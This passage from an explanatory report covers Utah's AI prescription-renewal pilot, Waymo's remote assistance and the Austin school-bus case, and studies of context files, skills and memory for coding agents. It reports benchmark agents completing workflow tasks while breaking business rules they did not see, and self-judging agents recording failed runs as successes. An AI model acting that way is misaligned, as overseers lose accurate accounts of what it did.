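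The Office did respond to more specific criticism. In its May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The state's slides later listed one drug as removed. The Office said these concerns came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. These critics contributed knowledge by reading the drug list, but they did not approve or refuse any renewals.

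In the memorandum, the Office was less strict about health records. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's record or arrange a telehealth appointment, but recommended only that the company offer both and note why patients decline. It argued that a strict rule would exclude people who may benefit most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew many prescriptions without a full record.

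The Office acknowledged that this comparison is imperfect, because the pilot covers chronic illness, where a patient's history matters most. Its claim that full records would add little is weaker. The Office based that claim on the list's exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposed laboratory tests for several drugs on the list.

The case for accepting some risk also depends on benefits that the state has yet to measure. The Office cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of these deaths, but only among patients who stop taking their medicines because renewing is difficult. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients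 take their medicines more regularly. Three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of these measurements for later phases.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, raised two other concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). As TechTarget summarises them, the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if an error injures a patient, and companies may greatly change an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny.

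The agreement preserves patients' right to seek compensation. But the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

Mello's second concern fits Doctronic's stated plans. Besides tuning the agent to approve more, Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. The Office's director must give written approval for amendments to the plan, which gives the state some control. However, the three phases are based on patient counts and do not restart when the software changes. The state has since named Mello to its advisory group on AI in healthcare.

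### The expansion of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. Nolla Health will go further than Doctronic by issuing first-time prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, based on photographs of the patient's face. None had started at the time, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*. Each company needs written approval before it moves to a later phase.

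The state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that third-party evaluators would help with oversight. This would address one weakness of Doctronic's first results, that they came from the company's own doctors.

Nolla also has a pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two doctors will review each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the agent must match the reviewing doctor's decision in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stop", a condition that makes the drug unsuitable and requires immediate escalation.

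The protection these thresholds give depends on how agreement is counted and how many patients have a hard stop. Doctronic would fail the first threshold with its 91% agreement, but would pass with 97% if a renewal counted as correct when either doctor agreed. If only ten patients with a hard stop apply and the agent stops them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%, however many other patients apply.

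## Waymo's remote assistants: human answers to a vehicle's questions

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives its cars authority over the driving from the start of every trip, unlike in Utah, where authority over renewals starts with doctors and may pass to the agent later. Waymo's remote assistants are knowledge contributors. They help only when a car requests it, by describing the situation, and the car decides what to do. In January 2026, a car in Austin, Texas, sent a question about whether a school bus had its signals on. A remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding.

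### Advice and remote driving

SAE International, a vehicle standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a human elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses this definition in its preliminary report on the Austin case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In remote driving, by contrast, the human steers, brakes and accelerates.

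Waymo classifies its system as SAE Level 4. Within certain areas or conditions, a Level 4 car does all the driving and must stop safely by itself if something fails.

Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive the car. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey questioned seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff, and his office published their replies. Tesla wrote that its operators may drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training when Waymo replied.

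### One request, step by step

Waymo's letter to Markey and its earlier explanation, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), describe how a request works:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant watches live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
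4. The assistant answers, on average within "a matter of seconds".
5. The car combines the answer with its own sensor data and proceeds, waits or rejects the advice. The assistant returns to the pool.

The car stays in control throughout. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an assistant answers.

This is escalation, so the assistants avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge described. But an assistant starts without knowing what is happening, as her operators do when an alarm calls them in. Rewinding the video helps only partly, since the car may be blocking traffic while the assistant watches.

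### How an answer enters the car's picture of the scene

The car's world model includes an explicit picture of its surroundings, with the lanes, vehicles and people its sensors have detected. A remote assistant's answer adds to that picture in real time. It concerns one place at one moment, unlike the standing rules people write for coding agents.

In Waymo's examples, the assistants' answers range from facts about the road to suggested routes. If construction cones are in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they close. The assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a path for it to consider. On one narrow, blocked street, an assistant guided a car to use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make more room for a truck.

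The car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. In another of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo wrote to Markey that it designed the system to refuse unsafe paths and tests this before every software release.

A factual answer is harder for the car to check. Its sensors can show that a path is clear of cyclists, but if it asks whether a bus's signals are active, that is probably because its sensors left the matter unclear. Waymo has not published how its software weighs a human answer against the car's own evidence when the two conflict.

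### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side. The road was undivided, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, heading east. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the car followed, and nobody was hurt.

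The car had been right to stop, and it moved after a human supplied a false fact. The assistant had no formal authority over the car, but the answer had much the same effect as an approval. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, argues that the case casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. The case contradicts the broad version of that assurance, but the narrower claim that the car refuses paths its sensors show to be unsafe could still be true, because the road ahead may have been clear.

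The staff also ask whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether delayed video was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines and the median one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds. Waymo published no worst-case figure, however, so an unusually long delay can't be ruled out.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't specify what the assistant saw, how long the answer took or whether the car would have moved anyway. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation is expected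 to take 12 to 14 months, so the final report would come in early 2027 at the soonest.

### How much weight a "No" deserves

How far an answer should change the car's picture depends on how sure the car already was. Let *c* be the car's own estimate that the signals are active, and *e* the share of questions that the assistant answers wrongly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

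*c* × *e* / (*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *e*))

Suppose the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, an invented figure:

| Car's estimate before asking | Chance that signals are active after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

A car with no clear answer of its own can largely rely on the assistant's, but one that had assigned 99% probability to a different answer should treat the assistant's as probably wrong. Waymo has not published the probability the Austin car had assigned.

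A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it may send the car past a child crossing the road rather than keep it waiting behind a parked bus. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for a "No". If the car's estimate was 90%, a second assistant's separate "No" would lower the chance that the correct answer was "Yes" from 16% to about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the assistants' mistakes are unrelated, but the same poor camera angle might mislead both. The EU's AI Act requires a similar double check for biometric matches.

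### The other school-bus incidents

Most public information about Waymo and school buses concerns the software, not the assistants. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It explained the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic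 citations and no collisions to the defect.

Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 passings by the time of the recall and 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another Austin case on 25 March.

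On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The number that involved an assistant's answer is not yet public.

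Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That may reflect a real improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while cases in Atlanta depend on observers.

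Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, and at least four of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January, before or after the Waymo car, had human drivers. Waymo claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimates that its record on these violations is perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for each group. Waymo's figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" is nationwide and too vague to give a rate for Austin.

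The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The students and their school could complain, call the police and collect video, but they had no authority over the cars, much like the customers in the opening example whose payments failed. The video contributed to two federal investigations.

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company wrote to Markey that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculated this figure itself, and the figure counts only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect it. The figure also covers many versions of the software, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not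 have revealed, as the August 2025 release did.

The record reflects the cars and assistants together, since the cars could ask for help on all those miles. It can't show how well the cars would drive without answers, or whether the assistants prevent more harm than they cause. The assistants probably do little to prevent sudden collisions, because Waymo leaves braking and evasive manoeuvres to the car. An answer that takes seconds would have come too late when a nine-year-old ran into the road in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her.

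### Staffing, response times and training

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will be parked or charging. Half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. A US team of senior staff handles collisions, police and towing.

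All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called these figures trade secrets and also withheld how often an answer changes the car's plan. Its other figures are enough to calculate an upper limit on the help each ride receives. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. Even without pauses, the assistants could spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride. At ten seconds per answer, they could be giving anywhere from zero to about ten answers per ride, so the public figures reveal little about how much Waymo depends on them.

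An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. If 1,000 cars sent a question in the same minute and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 210 questions a minute, and the last car would wait almost five minutes.

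Markey's staff focus on transmission delay, which has a median of 250 milliseconds from Waymo's overseas centres. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When a car has stopped to request help, a 250-millisecond delay matters less than the seconds an assistant needs to understand the scene, and a wrong answer can do harm even if it arrives quickly.

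The letter gives more detail on training. Assistants practise on recordings of real events, pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. Waymo measures their correctness and handling time. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry best-practice guide.

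Waymo has not published how often its assistants answer wrongly, and an audit of procedures can't replace an error rate. Measuring both correctness and speed is sensible, but measuring speed may push assistants to answer before they have looked closely.

Markey's office announced he would introduce legislation setting standards for where assistants work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. Reporting would show most clearly how much the cars depend on people, provided companies had to disclose errors as well as requests.

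### Whether the answers improve the software

The trust-usage-data loop applies only if Waymo uses the assistants' answers to change how its cars drive later. The company wrote to Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no figures and did not attribute the improvements to assistants' answers. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could train on them, but it has not confirmed that it does, either in the letter or in its public explanations.

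Requests per mile could also fall for several reasons. The software may handle more scenes without help, Waymo may have raised the level of uncertainty at which a car requests it, or the service may have expanded into easier streets. An overconfident version of the software could request less help and still be more dangerous, because a car won't request help when it wrongly calculates that it should drive on.

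Motional, another developer that answered Markey, was more specific. It wrote that paths reviewed by its assistants "can become high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help. It also reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Because these figures are shares, the drop could mean that requests about obstacles fell, that other requests rose, or both. Motional attributes the shift to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance but doesn't say how much of that improvement came from its assistants' answers.

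The school-bus repairs used other kinds of data, which came from people looking for failures, as with Anthropic's classifier. Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in illegal passings and rewrote the faulty behaviour. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met with Austin's school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns.

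Training on unchecked answers could even do harm. If the "No" from Michigan were stored with the car's video, it would label a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as having "no active signals". Developers who train robots on human takeovers face the same risk when the human makes a mistake.

Waymo could test whether the assistants' answers improve its software by training two versions on the same data, adding the answers to only one, and running both on recorded scenes that neither has encountered. Outsiders would also need the number of requests per mile for each type of question, measured while the rule for when the car asks stays the same, and the share of answers that were wrong or that the car rejected. The true state of the scene has to come from a source other than the assistant's answer. Austin already has such a source for school buses, because the cameras on its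 buses record when the stop arms are out.

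## Written knowledge for coding agents: does human expertise help?

A Waymo assistant's answer helps one car at one moment. Developers who use coding agents also write down knowledge that the agent can read before every later task. This makes them knowledge contributors, like the accountant in the opening example who added a rule about quarter-end backups.

Controlled tests of giving agents written knowledge seem to conflict. Files of general advice about a software project hardly changed how many coding tasks agents solved, but procedures that people had selected and checked for specialised jobs raised success rates by about 17 percentage points.

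### Context files, skills and memories

A context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that the harness loads into the model's context, usually at the start of a session. Developers use it to describe the project, list build and test commands, and set out conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects had a context file when Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*.

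A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts or templates. The agent starts with a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions if the job seems to match. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, although a skill published in several places may appear more than once.

A memory is a note that the agent writes itself, during or after a task, and retrieves later. A human may never read it.

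All three are written context, so unlike the limits Google's operators set for the cooling system, they work only if the model follows them.

### How one line changes an action

Suppose the developers of the online shop's website write this file:

```
# AGENTS.md
- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Run only the tests you need.
- The nightly build overwrites everything in generated/.
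  Edit the matching file in templates/ instead.
```

A customer reports that the invoice page has "Reciept" at the top, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. Without the last rule, the work might go like this:

1. The agent searches for "Reciept" and finds it in `generated/invoice.html`.
2. It corrects the spelling there and runs a test, which passes.
3. That night the build creates the page again from its template, and the mistake comes back.

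With the rule in its context, the agent finds the same page but opens `templates/invoice.html` and corrects the word there. The rule helps because it supplies a fact missing from the page the agent was about to edit. A more careful agent might have found the template by reading the build script, and then the rule would only have saved some steps. A general instruction such as "write clean code" would probably not have changed what the agent did.

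### Context files on coding tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues compared agents working with no context file, with a file that the agent generated using its recommended settings, and with the file that the project's developers had provided. Their first set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had developer-written context files, so the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXBench, from 138 tasks in 12 less-known Python projects that did.

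Four agents attempted each task once: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. An agent solved a task if its code passed all the tests.

| Context file | Benchmark | Average change in success | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written | CTXBench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
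| Developer-written | CTXBench | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. By this measure, none of these changes in success is distinguishable from luck. The evidence that human authors write better context files is also weak. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones in a direct comparison, with a p-value of 0.038, but this was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125.

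The agents used the context files. They ran `uv` 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But project overviews, which most of the context files contained, did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, drawn from three Python projects. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no context file, three times with the whole file always in context, and three times with a set of topic pages that it could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53–56% of its runs and Codex 53–59%, with no clear difference between conditions. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of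 detecting even a 30-point effect.

Khatri then examined failures in which the code failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. He concluded that the agents lacked skill at the task rather than facts about the project.

One line in a project's context file, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, may have changed how Claude Code worked without changing how often it succeeded. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file always in context, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. Average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri calls this result exploratory because it rests on a handful of tasks. Codex worked no faster with the warning.

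The effect on cost is also unsettled. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), another study found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced.

Passing tests is also a narrow measure of a context file's usefulness. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents detailed, precise task descriptions, so the agents already had much of what a developer might have told them. In the invented example, the agent that edits the wrong page could pass a test that afternoon, and a benchmark would count the task as solved, although the benefit of the rule would appear only the next morning.

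A file can therefore be worth having even if it leaves the success rate unchanged. With Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the average cost of a CTXBench task from $1.15 to $1.30. If one line in the file prevented an hour of repair work in one task out of 50, at $90 an hour, it would save an average of $1.80 per task. These savings are hypothetical, but they are consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to leave out model-written files for now and limit human-written ones to requirements the project's documentation doesn't already cover.

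### Expert skills and self-written skills

SkillsBench tests skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with curated skills and three times without. A program checked the results.

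Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One task was to identify flood risks from US river data. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistical distributions and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the US Geological Survey's standard method, with the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

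With three of the combinations, the researchers also asked the agent to write its own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
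| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, but only partly because the advice was poor. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills in the second session. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took up time that the agent needed for the task. When an agent did use its own skill, mistakes could carry over. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the agent wrote a script whose checks were too loose to catch implausible output. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the faulty parts of the program being tested, so it supplied answers for that task rather than a reusable procedure.

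In an earlier edition of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points across seven combinations, while self-written skills lowered them by only 1.3. The benefit of curated skills has therefore been more consistent between editions than the size of the harm from self-written ones.

It is less certain that human authorship made the difference. Contributors drew the curated skills from public collections or their own experience, and reviewers checked them for errors. But the project screened the task instructions, not the skills, for AI-written text, so some skills may have been written with a model's help. Human selection and checking may matter as much as human writing.

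### Why the results differ

Gloaguen and colleagues used developers' context files as they found them, whereas the SkillsBench reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on the reviewers' 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Because of this selection, a typical skill on a typical task would probably help by less than 16.6 points.

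Results also depend on what the model learned in training. Curated skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that training covers common programming methods well but specialised procedures less. This would also explain part of the weak result for context files, since both experiments on them used Python, one of the most familiar languages. Newer models may need general advice even less, but their training still won't include local facts, such as which of a shop's folders the nightly build overwrites.

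A model's overall strength poorly predicts how much it will gain from skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex started at 46.8% and gained 19.7 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash started lower, at 41.1%, and gained only 7.1. The gain also depends on the harness. Without skills, Opus 4.7 performed about equally well in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open-source harness. With the same skills, it reached 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

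Short instructions seem to work better than long ones. Compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length skills 21.5, detailed skills 14.5, and the longest skills 0.7. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. But these figures compare different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to shorten the skills for the same tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect from the length of context files.

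Curated skills lowered average success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state when a skill does not apply and include a simpler fallback.

### Notes that agents write from experience

The self-written skills in SkillsBench do not show whether agents can learn by taking notes, because the agent wrote them before solving the task, under instructions not to solve it, and so had no results to learn from. Other systems write notes after the work. Using the agent would then produce notes that make it more reliable, which could complete the trust-usage-data loop without retraining the model. Whether this works depends on how the agent finds out which runs went well.

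*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in three roles. The first attempts the task, the second looks for lessons in the attempt, and the third adds these lessons to a list as separate items. The method can work without human labels if the environment gives a reliable signal, such as whether a program ran correctly. Without such a signal, the lessons can make results worse.

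*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes two related methods. Agent Workflow Memory extracts short reusable routines from earlier runs. ReasoningBank stores general strategies and has the agent judge its own runs, so it can be used where no test exists.

The weakness of self-judgement is that errors get filed as lessons. Let *s* be the share of tasks the agent solves and *a* the share of runs it judges correctly, whether they succeeded or failed. Among the runs it records as successes, the share that really failed is

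(1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*) + *s* × *a*)

Suppose the agent is right 85% of the time about whether a run succeeded. If it solves 70% of tasks, about 7% of the runs it records as successes are failures. If it solves only 20%, the share rises to 41%. Its notes would be least trustworthy on hard tasks, where it most needs help. A software test or a developer's correction provides better feedback, but someone has to write the test or notice the error.

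Several newer methods revise skills based on results, but their scores are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that two of them, SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, used earlier versions of SkillsBench, which had different tasks.

### How notes go wrong

A note can become false after it is written, which researchers call context rot. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, a check of 356 software projects found that 23.0% had context files that referred to outdated parts of the code. Such a check can detect a reference to a deleted function, but not a wrong figure for how long the tests take.

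Agents may follow a stale note even when better information is available. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's usual airline and books it after the user has switched, even though the current context has the right answer. In the project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project now uses a program that compares recent changes with the documents and warns the agent when a document may be out of date.

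Rules can also conflict. If one developer writes "install packages with uv" and another later adds "use pip for the payment service", the agent has to guess whether the second rule is an exception or a replacement. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) warns that such conflicts can remain when an agent merges memories without working out which takes priority.

Rewriting can also lose detail. A model that condenses "use pip for the payment service until March" may keep the exception and drop the date. In one example from *Agentic Context Engineering*, a single rewrite cut a long set of notes to less than 1% of its length, and the agent then did worse than with no notes. The paper's method therefore adds and edits separate items. A false claim, however, can survive repeated rewriting of a memory, as *KEEPER* (2026) describes.

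False entries can spread as well as persist. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, repeats the error, and stores the new run as another example. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) argues that deleting the first record may then be too late because later notes already contain the error.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent went wrong by following a note. The note was wrong in 20% of the failures, and in most of the others it was valid but the agent applied it in the wrong situation or misused it. A language model classified the causes, so the percentages are approximate, and they don't show how often memory helps. The paper proposes linking each note to the run it came from, so that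 the agent can check the evidence before acting.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every rule in notes maintained by people have an owner, a reason, a failure it should prevent, an occasion for review and a condition for deleting it. Changes should be small enough for a reviewer to see what each one does. This takes ongoing work, which a developer may not expect when adding a line takes only a minute.

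Builders of expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules, faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the slow work of getting knowledge out of experts and into such systems the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Digital Equipment Corporation used one of these systems, XCON, to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how to fit them together. New products kept making its rules out of date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year. Language models have made it easier to supply the initial knowledge, since they already have much general knowledge and can use rules written in plain English, but somebody still has to keep the rules current.

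### Explicit models of a business

Many companies already have their rules in a form that computers can carry out, inside the software that manages staff, equipment and support requests. An agent that works through this software may see only whether each action succeeded, and not what else it changed. An explicit model of the business would list the things involved, the rules for each action and all its effects. For handing out equipment, it might look like this:

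```
assign(asset, employee)
  allowed if:  employee's clearance >= asset's level
  effect 1:    employee holds the asset
  effect 2:    if employee now holds more than 3 assets,
               clearance falls by 1
  effect 3:    if clearance fell, the system takes back
               any asset above the new level
```

The rules come from an example in *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), but the notation and the numbers below are invented. An employee with clearance 3 holds three basic assets, and the agent has to give her two more, both of level 3. Each assignment looks permissible when checked on its own against her current clearance. The agent assigns the first asset and receives a success message. She now holds four assets, so her clearance drops to 2 and the system takes the new asset back. The agent then assigns the second, which breaks the clearance rule, and receives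 another success message. A human approver who saw only the agent's request and these messages would probably have approved both steps.

Gupta and colleagues, from the company Skyfall AI, built a test environment on ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer automated workflows. They gave four models 50 tasks that took 13 steps on average. In one condition the agent received only the direct reply to each action. In the other it also received a log of every change the action had caused in the database. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks:

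| Model | Completed, replies only | Of these, no rule broken | Completed, with log | Of these, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 2 | 29 | 15 |
| Opus 4.5 | 13 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

Counting only completed tasks would greatly overstate how well these agents performed. Without the log, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them. With the log, it completed 15 tasks without breaking a rule, up from 2, but still broke a rule in another 14. The average cost per task doubled, from $1.79 to $3.60. With only 50 tasks, smaller gains, such as Opus 4.5's rise from 4 to 7, could be due to chance.

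The log records effects that have already happened, so these gains come from seeing side effects, not from predicting them. Gupta and colleagues tested prediction separately, scoring each model by the number of changes it predicted correctly divided by the number of all changes that were either predicted or real. An agent that predicted two changes correctly and missed eight others would score 20%. No model reached 30%, and the models typically missed side effects in tables not mentioned in the action.

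Accurate prediction could be more useful than a log, because the agent could avoid a harmful action instead of discovering it afterwards. The benchmark doesn't measure that benefit. It also hid the workflows' rules from the agent in both conditions. A third condition, in which people gave the agent the relevant rules in writing, would show how much of the improvement a knowledge contributor could provide without a full log.

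## Robots corrected by people: learning from interventions

People usually teach a robot arm by demonstration, because it is much harder to write down how firmly to pull on a shirt sleeve than to tell a coding agent which folder to edit. An operator steers the arm through the task many times, and a neural network learns to copy the movements. This network, called the robot's policy, turns camera images into the next movement.

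A robot trained only on demonstrations tends to drift into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The usual remedy is to let it work while an operator watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The operator is a corrector with the authority to override any movement. These interventions are recorded for the next round of training, whereas the engineer's repair of the payment servers in the opening example taught the agent nothing.

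### Why a copied skill drifts

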